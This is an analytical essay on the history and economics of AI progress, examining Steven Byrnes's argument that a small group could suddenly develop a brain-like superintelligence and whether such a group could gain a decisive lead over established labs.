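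Cost wasn't the obstacle for Google. Outsiders estimate that GPT-3's final training run cost around $5 million, less than Google's parent company spent on research and development every two hours in 2019. Google trained a transformer with 11 billion parameters that year and also built a chatbot, but didn't release it, reportedly in part because of worries about what it might write. OpenAI had no search business or comparable reputation to protect. This fits Arrow's point about firms replacing their own products, though Google's managers may just not have expected scale to work so well.

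How big a jump GPT-3 was depends on the measure. It had about ten times as many parameters as the largest comparable model. Its prediction error showed no jump, staying close to the curve OpenAI had already published. On a standard sample of newspaper text, its perplexity was 20.5, compared with a previous record of 35.8. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average.) But on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers were trying to improve on, GPT-3 scored 72 after seeing a few examples, while the best specialised system scored 89. Its novelty was that one model could attempt almost any task from a short description, which few people had been measuring.

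Sutskever, who had moved to OpenAI, later called the years up to about 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he expected another age of research from 2026. If he's right, the next big idea may again come from someone whose main advantage isn't computing power.

### Well-funded programmes that disappointed

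While neural networks were short of money, governments and companies spent heavily on other approaches to AI. The most successful were expert systems, which apply rules that programmers extracted from human specialists. DENDRAL, begun in 1965, took almost ten years to build and could work out the structure of certain molecules about as well as expert chemists. Many firms adopted expert systems in the 1980s, and some saved a lot of money. But the National Research Council calls these systems brittle because a small change in knowledge or practice could make a program obsolete.

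In October 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logic. The United States and Britain responded with their own programmes, which suggests that fear of a rival can direct public money as strongly as evidence does. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme aimed to produce a robot land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing air battles at sea.

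Of these programmes, Europe's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, came closest to searching for a different kind of AI. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising the project's aims and management, and Markram lost control of it the following year.

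| Programme | Money | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | $850 million planned; the government spent about $400 million | Working parallel computers that found few users |
| Strategic Computing | $1 billion planned over ten years | Faster computers and some useful software, but missed milestones in AI |
| Human Brain Project | Over €1 billion planned, about €600 million received | Brain atlases and research software, but no simulated human brain |

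Ordinary computers caused much of symbolic AI's trouble in the 1980s. Start-ups had built expensive machines for running LISP, the field's favourite programming language, but general-purpose workstations soon made them unnecessary. Japan's special hardware had the same problem. The Human Brain Project struggled because nobody knew which details of a brain a simulation had to include.

These failures make the history of neural networks less encouraging for anyone choosing what to fund. In 1985 a careful investor would have had good reasons to prefer expert systems, which already had customers. Each of the large programmes also committed early to a particular design or goal. Neural networks survived on small grants long enough to benefit from graphics chips and photographs on the web, both created for other purposes.

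### How uneven algorithmic progress has been

Algorithmic progress looks more gradual when it is measured than when its history is told through famous inventions. In a 2013 review of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem, Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. Most of that contribution came from small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, repeat her warning that these fields probably improved faster than average.

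Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute language models need for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to a halving every eight months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

Researchers began with a small modern transformer and swapped its components for older versions, one at a time, to see how much extra compute it needed to reach the same score. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined gain was 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding estimates for other known innovations still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

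Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a better level it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas the other changes they tested gave about the same benefit at every size. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023 (the very largest used far more), and arrived at this breakdown:

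| Source of improvement | Factor by which it cuts compute |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The better balance came from a 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. This balance also matters more at large scale, and together with the transformer it accounts for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. On this evidence, progress in the core algorithm was extremely uneven, and most of the apparently steady improvement after 2017 came from running one invention, the transformer, on more and more chips.

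At the compute levels of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. Training budgets were growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, so the advantage was worth about three years of extra spending:

ln(77) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 3.1 years

Ho largely accepts the argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, although it undermines the usual reading of his own estimate. His main objection is that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. He also thinks that better training data explains much of the progress. His best guess for all software improvements, including data and later training stages, is a factor of 10 a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

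The evidence for the importance of data has since strengthened. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of seven public model designs and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. They add that better designs may matter mainly by preventing very large training runs from breaking down, an effect that small experiments can't show.

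In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) reaches a similar view from published results. He thinks the transformer was a major advance and that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps another factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He counts longer context, better data, reinforcement learning and hardware-specific tuning separately. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data.

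Byrnes cares about these numbers because they bear on an older argument. Some people think that anyone who applies machine learning to a task soon gets close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Others expect thousands of person-years of further work to improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude in total. Byrnes thinks LLMs support the first view, which fits his expectation that the next paradigm will bring a sudden advance, but he calls the analogy weak evidence.

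Readers made several good objections. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a training method that may double efficiency by itself. One of the paper's contributors answered that these were important but mostly came after the study's mid-2023 cutoff. Another reader argued that reinforcement learning should count as algorithmic progress, because it lets a small model do things that a much larger one can't do without it. Byrnes raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10 after the first round of comments, and admits he has never trained an LLM. These objections weaken any exact figure for later years more than they weaken the claim that one architecture dominated early progress.

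An idea whose benefit grows with scale is hard for a poor laboratory to recognise. Suppose that idea A always cuts compute threefold, while idea B slightly hurts small models but gains a factor of two with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute, relative to a small trial | Benefit of A | Benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 51 |

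A researcher with a small budget would drop a method that beats its rivals only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and neural networks were rather like that, since they lost to simpler methods until data and computers had grown enough. Their history is a reason to think that other overlooked ideas of this kind exist. The need for scale also favours large firms, which can run the big trials and get most of the benefit. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model famous for its low training cost, depended on techniques that work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

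An advance that depends on scale is normally more gradual, because the benefit arrives only as budgets grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even if automated research produced much better algorithms, capabilities would not rise very far until developers had enough compute to use them. In 2012 and 2017, the necessary budgets were still years away. But a similar idea discovered in 2026 could run almost immediately on data centres that firms have built for LLMs.

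### How much warning there was

Rosenblatt's perceptron came more than 50 years before AlexNet, and for most of that time people who declined to invest in neural networks lost nothing. Once results improved, funding followed quickly. DARPA's programme began about three years after the 1986 paper. In 2013, within months of the contest, Google bought the start-up of AlexNet's three creators, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after GPT-2 and ten months before GPT-3. The delays have since become shorter, and rivals copied reasoning models within months.

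This history mostly supports Christiano's expectation that investors notice a promising technology before it becomes overwhelming. They noticed neural networks because even weak ones were useful for reading cheques and recognising speech. If a direction produces nothing useful until it works very well, as Byrnes expects of the next paradigm, investors would have far less evidence of its promise.

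AlexNet also had unusually weak competition. Its rivals had stopped improving, and few companies cared about the image-labelling contest it won. A neglected direction that reaches the same stage now would have to overtake LLMs, which are still improving fast. Even matching them would take a far larger advance than AlexNet's, which surprised the field in 2012.

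## The argument that an unpursued kind of AI could arrive suddenly

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that a small group will develop a new kind of AI that goes from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. "Foom" is slang for a sudden rise to that level. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

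His argument has five premises:

1. The human brain runs a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out.
2. LLMs lack this algorithm and will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them.
3. An AI that used it would need very little computing power, perhaps one consumer graphics chip, even for training.
4. Such an AI would not start by imitating human text, so making it useful at all would be nearly as hard as making it superhuman.
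5. Therefore only 0–30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, would separate an obscure project from superintelligence.

A team of 15, about the size of the one that built AlphaGo, could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By contrast, Byrnes says that crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs become superintelligent.

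One can accept the first two premises and still expect the new kind of AI to improve over many years. The argument doesn't require self-improving AI, which was central to Yudkowsky's argument. Byrnes thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research will already be good at everything else, so the jump will be over by then.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He regards it as about 100 million similar units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns from experience. People have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design, though none of these had much to do with life on the African savannah. That design also has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes (two bits for each of about 3 billion base pairs), and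 only part of the genome concerns the brain.

He doesn't think the algorithm is easy to find. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six or so layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what a cortex does, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

Some readers doubted that the cortex contains anything AI researchers lack. One quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader pointed out that several recent network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Another reader, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help select actions), thought the cortex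 does roughly what a transformer does and that LLMs lack the other parts of the brain. If so, developers could add the missing parts to an LLM one at a time, and progress would be gradual. Byrnes thinks the other parts are either irrelevant to LLMs or already familiar to the people who build them.

The brain proves that a learning system with human abilities can exist and can run on about 20 watts. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple, because the human genome's 750 megabytes leave room for many separate tricks. Even a short algorithm can take a long time to find.

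### Whether somebody would have found it already

Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. He lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. No rich industry was searching for any of these, so they don't show that an industry as large as AI would miss a much better method.

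He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero of the function has a real part of exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A prize of $1 million had not produced a proof, and Byrnes supposed that the problem was just hard. Perhaps even billions of dollars from companies would not have solved it, he wrote, and the proof might still turn out to be elegant. A simple learning algorithm could stay hidden in the same way.

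Seventeen months later the example was out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, although it had improved a bound on the share of zeros that obey it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the problem was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, explains that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as a paper in English.

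*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported the same day that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day later. A version of 76,000 lines existed by 25 November, so the first version was much longer than necessary.

The hypothesis was provable all along but remained open for 167 years, so it is still a good example of people missing something valuable for a long time, though no longer of something that large investment fails to find. The proof came only three months after Claude's failed attempt, so if a simple and powerful learning algorithm exists, AI may find it much sooner than we would expect from the history of human research.

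### What LLMs have done since the essay

Byrnes did not argue in the essay for his premise that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, and said the world would probably find out "quite soon". He said, for example, that they would never write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A proof that a mathematician and Claude found together doesn't meet that standard. But Byrnes also expected LLMs to remain research aids in the same category as Google or a programming tool, and the proof is strong evidence against that.

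He restated his view a few months before the proof, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). Imitative learning includes pretraining and any other training on examples of what to write, and RL is reinforcement learning. Byrnes compares the two by how far each raises the chance of solving a problem. Suppose that an untrained network would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, that imitation raises its chance to 0.1%, and that reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Measured in bits, or doublings of the chance of success, they contribute:

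imitation: log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 ÷ 10⁻³) ≈ 10 bits

Byrnes agrees that the last 10 bits matter a lot in practice, because a system that works 90% of the time is far more useful than one that almost never works. But he argues that LLMs get most of their knowledge from people. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, overtook centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go by playing against itself for up to 72 hours, and he sees nothing comparable in LLMs. One commenter objected that some bits are far more important than others, since a good way of reasoning may take up very little space compared with facts about which pastry a particular bakery is known for.

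If Byrnes is right about imitation, LLMs should do best where people have written a lot and a computer can check the answers. Number theory in Lean meets both conditions, so the Riemann proof fits this part of his account. He still believes people can do a kind of "figuring things out" over long periods that LLMs never will, but he admits it is tricky to turn this into predictions about what LLMs will achieve. The premise is therefore hard to refute, but impressive results from LLMs should gradually reduce confidence in it.

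The proof also bears on who would discover a new paradigm. Some people expect LLM agents to do it, but Byrnes disagreed in 2025. Checking a new learning algorithm takes more than checking a proof, because somebody has to train a system with it and see how well the system learns. But if training is as cheap as Byrnes believes, a frontier lab could have thousands of LLM agents testing ideas at once, which makes his doubts about LLMs less plausible. He adds that he may not care who makes the discovery, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards, but it matters a lot to anyone asking whether outsiders will get there first.

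None of this affects his premises about the brain, about compute, or about the short distance from useful to superhuman.

### How much computing power it would take

Byrnes bases his guess that one gaming chip would be enough mainly on his views about what calculations the brain performs. He also predicts that the new AI would need 1,000 times less training compute than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new AI would take about 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and to train a system to adult human level in perhaps two weeks.

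Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this in a comment on the essay. He expects the first systems to be far less efficient than a brain, needing perhaps 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Another estimate in the comments is that the compute of a human lifetime is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. The table shows how long each amount of compute would take if every chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs usually take at least twice as long, and some methods can't use so many chips at once.

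| Assumption | Operations | Ten chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 23 days | 3 minutes |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 1 year | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 human lifetimes | 3 × 10²⁶ | 950 years | 35 days |

Byrnes's figures are roughly consistent with each other, since 23 days is close to two weeks. If Greenblatt is right, only the owner of a very large data centre could build the first version. He expects someone to build it more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, and he thinks it would automate large parts of AI research. The transformer offers some precedent, since Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew with scale. But the data centre's owner would have to take an interest in a method that still looked worse than an LLM.

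*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post that responds partly to Byrnes, concludes that training such an AI would probably take at least 1,000 times the computation that the best consumer chip can offer. Memory is another problem. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse counts as a four-bit parameter, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold 64 billion, or about one in 2,300.

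Byrnes thinks much of the brain's detail serves no useful function. By analogy, engineers need 22 parameters to describe a transistor's physics, but in a computer the transistor only has to switch on and off. Nobody knows how far this reasoning applies to synapses. However, even 1,000 gaming cards would cost only about $2 million at list price, which a start-up could afford. If the true requirement is close to 1,000 cards, Byrnes would be wrong that one chip is enough but could still be right that a small group could build such an AI.

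### Whether the brain learns from less data

People seem to need much less data to learn than LLMs do. A 12-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, while a leading LLM trains on tens of trillions of tokens. Researchers call the ability to learn from little data "sample efficiency". In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that LLMs' sample efficiency has improved much in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data instead. If the brain has a better learning algorithm, one would expect it to result in higher sample efficiency.

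*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the gap between humans and neural networks to unfair comparisons. Humans come to a new task with years of experience and whatever evolution has built in, while a new network starts with neither. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and keys. The time people needed to finish it rose from less than two minutes to more than 20. Children also learn from what they see, and by the post's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a frontier LLM contains.

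Byrnes answered that people born blind, or who are both deaf and blind, are basically as intelligent as everyone else. They receive only a tiny part of the usual sights and sounds, so these can't be the main explanation.

The post also points out that the brain is larger than any LLM, and that larger networks need less data. The Chinchilla study gave a formula for this, which another group corrected in 2024:

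penalty ≈ 1.82 + 482 ÷ (parameters)^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ (tokens)^0.366

Suppose a frontier model has 10 trillion parameters, as Claude Mythos is rumoured to have, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. According to the formula, a network 15 times larger, with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, would perform as well with 16 trillion tokens. Even an infinitely large network would need about 10 trillion. Size therefore reduces the data requirement by a factor of 2.5, or 4 at most. The gap between a child's words and an LLM's tokens is about 400,000-fold. The formula may not hold so far outside the range of the original experiments, but if it does, size explains very little of this gap. Size probably explains more for self-driving cars, because the network inside a car is thousands of times smaller than a brain.

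The post is more convincing about the cost of training. Many known methods for learning more from each example use extra compute. In one, a model learns from pairs of related documents, then generates new documents to train on. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real data would have given. EfficientZero V2, a newer version of the Atari-playing system from the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, uses extra compute to plan ahead and re-examine old experience. An AI that learned from as little data as a person might therefore be expensive to train. There are exceptions, such as first training language models briefly on moving patterns produced by simple rules, which helps them learn text faster.

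Byrnes says that sample efficiency was not his main reason for expecting low compute, but he thinks a real difference remains after correcting for experience. Nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The post's author agrees that some ideas are missing, but sees a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Byrnes is more convincing on whether the gap is real, but he hasn't shown that closing it would take little compute, which his prediction about gaming chips depends on.

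### From useful to superhuman

LLMs became useful early because they copy what people have written, but Byrnes thinks this also makes it hard for them to get far beyond human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. If it could reach human level, he argues, it could keep improving with a little more research and training time. Developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, or make many copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for missing details in the 100,000 papers that neuroscientists have written about the brain.

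He challenges people who expect slow progress to name the bottleneck. It would have to let the system do impressive work and yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. Greenblatt's answer is efficiency. Going from 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute to a single lifetime's would take a lot of research, and the history of LLMs gives several possible speeds:

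| Assumed rate of improvement | Gain per year | Years to become 1,000 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate for core LLM algorithms since 2018 | 1.3-fold | 26 |
| Compute requirement halves every eight months | 2.8-fold | 6.6 |
| Anson Ho's best guess for all LLM software | 10-fold | 3 |

Efficiency would have to improve 32-fold each year to close a thousandfold gap within Byrnes's two years. But in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes concludes from LLMs that researchers quickly get close to the best that a method can do. If so, no thousandfold gap would be left to close. He adds that with a method that needs little compute, researchers could test ideas much faster than LLM developers can. The record of LLMs doesn't settle this disagreement, because progress would look equally slow whether there was little left to discover or the remaining discoveries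 were hard to make.

Greenblatt also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. In chess and Go, programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. For AlphaZero itself, he estimates that ten times more compute was worth two to four standard deviations of skill among Go players. (In a typical population, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) He places a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and strongly superhuman play at 7.5. To cover the 5.5 between them, a system needs:

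extra compute = 10^(5.5 ÷ standard deviations gained per tenfold increase)

| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Extra compute | Chips, starting from ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24-fold | 240 |
| 2 | 560-fold | 5,600 |
| 1.2 | 38,000-fold | 380,000 |

Greenblatt rounds the first two results to a range of 30 to 300. The last row uses the rate he expects around the level of top human experts. A start-up could easily rent 240 chips, but 380,000 would fill one of the world's largest data centres. Byrnes's picture of superintelligence in a basement therefore depends on steep returns as well as a starting point that needs few chips, unless better algorithms compensate.

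Developers could also combine an early version with LLMs, or train it on more human examples than a person ever sees. Greenblatt expects them to do so because the AI would be useful sooner, and progress would then be smoother. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. A device in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would make it harder for her to learn. Greenblatt replied that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on random code makes them better in many other settings. AlphaGo's history supports Greenblatt, because the original version learned from human games before DeepMind built one that learned without them.

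Another commenter argued that evolution works through small changes that are each useful, so if the brain's algorithm combines 20 innovations, researchers who had found only some of them should have a weaker AI that still works. It might cost too much to run, or be only as capable as an unskilled worker. Someone else replied that the modern steam engine developed step by step from cruder ones, but a person who copies it part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

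*Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, by the writer Gwern, proposes training extremely large networks with unusually big adjustments at each step. The networks would perform poorly until near the end of training and then generalise very well. If this worked, it would be another way for progress to stay hidden, because someone who judged the method by its early results would give up too soon.

Byrnes accepts that weaker versions would come first, but claims they would do nothing impressive that LLMs can't already do. That claim becomes more plausible as LLMs improve. A program that learned like a bright seven-year-old would have astonished people in 2015, but few customers would pay for it in 2026. AI researchers would probably still notice it, because it would learn from so little data, and some of them could persuade an investor to fund a bigger version. The world might get two years'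 warning or almost none, depending on whether the developers published those early results.

### LeCun, Silver, Sutton and Sutskever

Several of the best-known AI researchers agree with Byrnes that LLMs are missing something important, and investors have put billions of dollars into their companies. These researchers disagree with him about how suddenly a better method would arrive.

Yann LeCun wants world models to learn from video and other sensory data, and to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every pixel. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he said researchers might have such systems working on a small scale within three to five years, and would then have to scale them up. A year earlier, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would come gradually and not be "an event".

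In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and that AI should learn from long streams of its own experience. Its rewards would come from measurable results in the world, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's heart rate. They give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. Silver and Sutton also suggest that the time needed for real-world trials, such as those of a new drug, may naturally slow AI that improves itself.

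Sutton disagrees with Byrnes about compute. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes Sutton's 2019 conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". A method that keeps improving with more compute would favour whoever has the most chips, whereas Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people to be able to afford the training. According to the blog youngju.dev (2026), Sutton now thinks that LLMs rely on a finite supply of human text and are still weak at search, which here includes creating new data by interacting with the world, although people often read his 2019 conclusion as support for scaling up LLMs.

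In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top. This resembles Byrnes's premise that most of the work comes before a brain-like AI is useful, but it doesn't imply that the remaining work would take less than two years.

Ilya Sutskever's view is probably the closest to Byrnes's. He told Patel in November 2025 that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he sees human learning as evidence that something better is possible. He also argued that finding a new idea doesn't require the largest computers, since AlexNet used two graphics chips and the experiments behind the transformer used no more than 64. He expected AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, while Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years for his new paradigm.

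Sutskever imagines the first such system as something like a very able and eager 15-year-old that would know little at first and learn different jobs after its release. He thinks such systems could lead to very rapid economic growth, and that copies which pooled what they learned might together become superintelligent. He has also come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it can do. But Byrnes thinks the developers will probably have superintelligence before they release anything.

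## Whether an outside discovery would give its finders a decisive lead

If Byrnes is right that developers would reach superintelligence before releasing anything, rivals would have nothing to copy until it was too late. On a slower schedule, the finders would still have to train a much larger version of their system, which takes chips, money and usually more staff. Meanwhile they would have to keep the method secret, or else improve it faster than firms with far more computers. Their lead would also have to last until they had used it to change something that rivals couldn't reverse by catching up.

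### How quickly rivals copy

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. It hid most of the models' written-out reasoning from users and said little about how it had trained them. Google released an experimental reasoning model 14 weeks later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, with a paper explaining the training. R1 did about as well in mathematics and programming as the full version of o1. Epoch AI dates that version to 17 December, five weeks before R1.

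| Advance | Announced | A rival that roughly matched it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 7 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The length of these delays depends on which rival one counts. A few smaller companies, for example, had models as large as GPT-3 well before Meta released its own. The protein case is the most striking because a university group did the copying with much less computing power than Google DeepMind had. The group started from a short conference presentation of AlphaFold 2 and came close to its accuracy before DeepMind had published the details.

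Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were still close behind the leading models in 2026. DeepSeek said in April that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. At the rate of progress since 2024, that gap equals 3.5 to 7 points on Epoch AI's index.

How much such a delay matters depends on how fast the new method is improving. If its abilities double every year, a 130-day head start makes the leader's system 28% more capable. If they double every two weeks, it makes the system about 600 times more capable. A delay that hardly matters among LLM companies could therefore be decisive with a method that improves as quickly as Byrnes expects.

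The delays in the table also start at the announcement, not the discovery. The press reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, so OpenAI may have had the main idea at least 14 months before R1 appeared. An outside group that didn't need customers could stay silent longer.

DeepSeek was unusually well prepared to copy o1. It had published R1's reinforcement learning method in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and had just finished a strong LLM to apply the method to. OpenAI mainly showed it that this kind of training worked very well at scale. A firm trying to copy a brain-like learning algorithm might have no suitable software and nobody who understood the idea. It could train an LLM on the new system's answers, as firms do to imitate each other's models, but that wouldn't give the LLM the new system's way of learning.

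The atomic bomb took longer to copy. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, four years after the United States, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project and an official American account of the work. But much of that time went into producing plutonium, and an algorithm doesn't need a comparable industry. If the method is as simple as Byrnes believes, a rival who read a full description might have it running within weeks. Most of the delay would probably come earlier, while rivals failed to notice an unfamiliar method or refused to believe its results.

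### Buying the finders

An established firm that can't copy an idea may be able to hire the people who had it. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, two years before AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. DeepMind kept its research direction and gained access to Google's chips, but Google owned the result.

More recently, large companies have often hired a start-up's leaders while leaving the start-up in existence. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. That August, Google made a similar agreement with Character.AI for a reported $2.7 billion. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight inventors, who had left Google three years before. Google's price was less than the four largest investors'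 combined capital spending over a day and a half.

Founders can refuse to sell, but a competitor can still hire people who know their plans. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, and when Sutskever declined, it hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, one of the few people who knew its plans. A group that expected a decisive lead would have good reason to turn down any price. Its employees and investors might be less sure, and the group's need for computers would give them a reason to accept.

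### Who owns the computers

A compute overhang is computing power that was built for one method but that a better method could use immediately. AlexNet's creators had no such overhang in 2012, whereas a method discovered in 2026 could run in the data centres that firms have built for LLMs. The first jump in performance could therefore be much larger than AlexNet's, provided that the new method suits the chips in those data centres.

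However, most of those chips belong to or are under contract to the established firms. Suppose that an outside group finds a method that needs 100 times less compute than an LLM for the same performance, and that it has one-thousandth of a frontier lab's compute. Its effective compute, measured by what the lab's old method would need to do as well, is:

100 × 1/1,000 = 1/10 of the lab's

So the group is still behind the lab even while nobody else knows the method. Once the lab copies it, the lab's effective compute rises 100-fold and the group has a thousandth as much again. To be ahead before the lab copies the method, the group needs:

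compute saving × share of the lab's compute > 1

A group with one-thousandth of the compute needs a saving of more than 1,000-fold. The table also shows how many years training budgets would normally take to grow by the same factor as each saving, at the rate of 4.1-fold a year from Gundlach and colleagues' study.

| Compute saving | Group's effective compute before the lab copies (lab = 1) | Jump in the lab's effective compute when it copies |
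|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.01 | 1.6 years |
| 100-fold | 0.1 | 3.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 1 | 4.9 years |
| 10,000-fold | 10 | 6.5 years |

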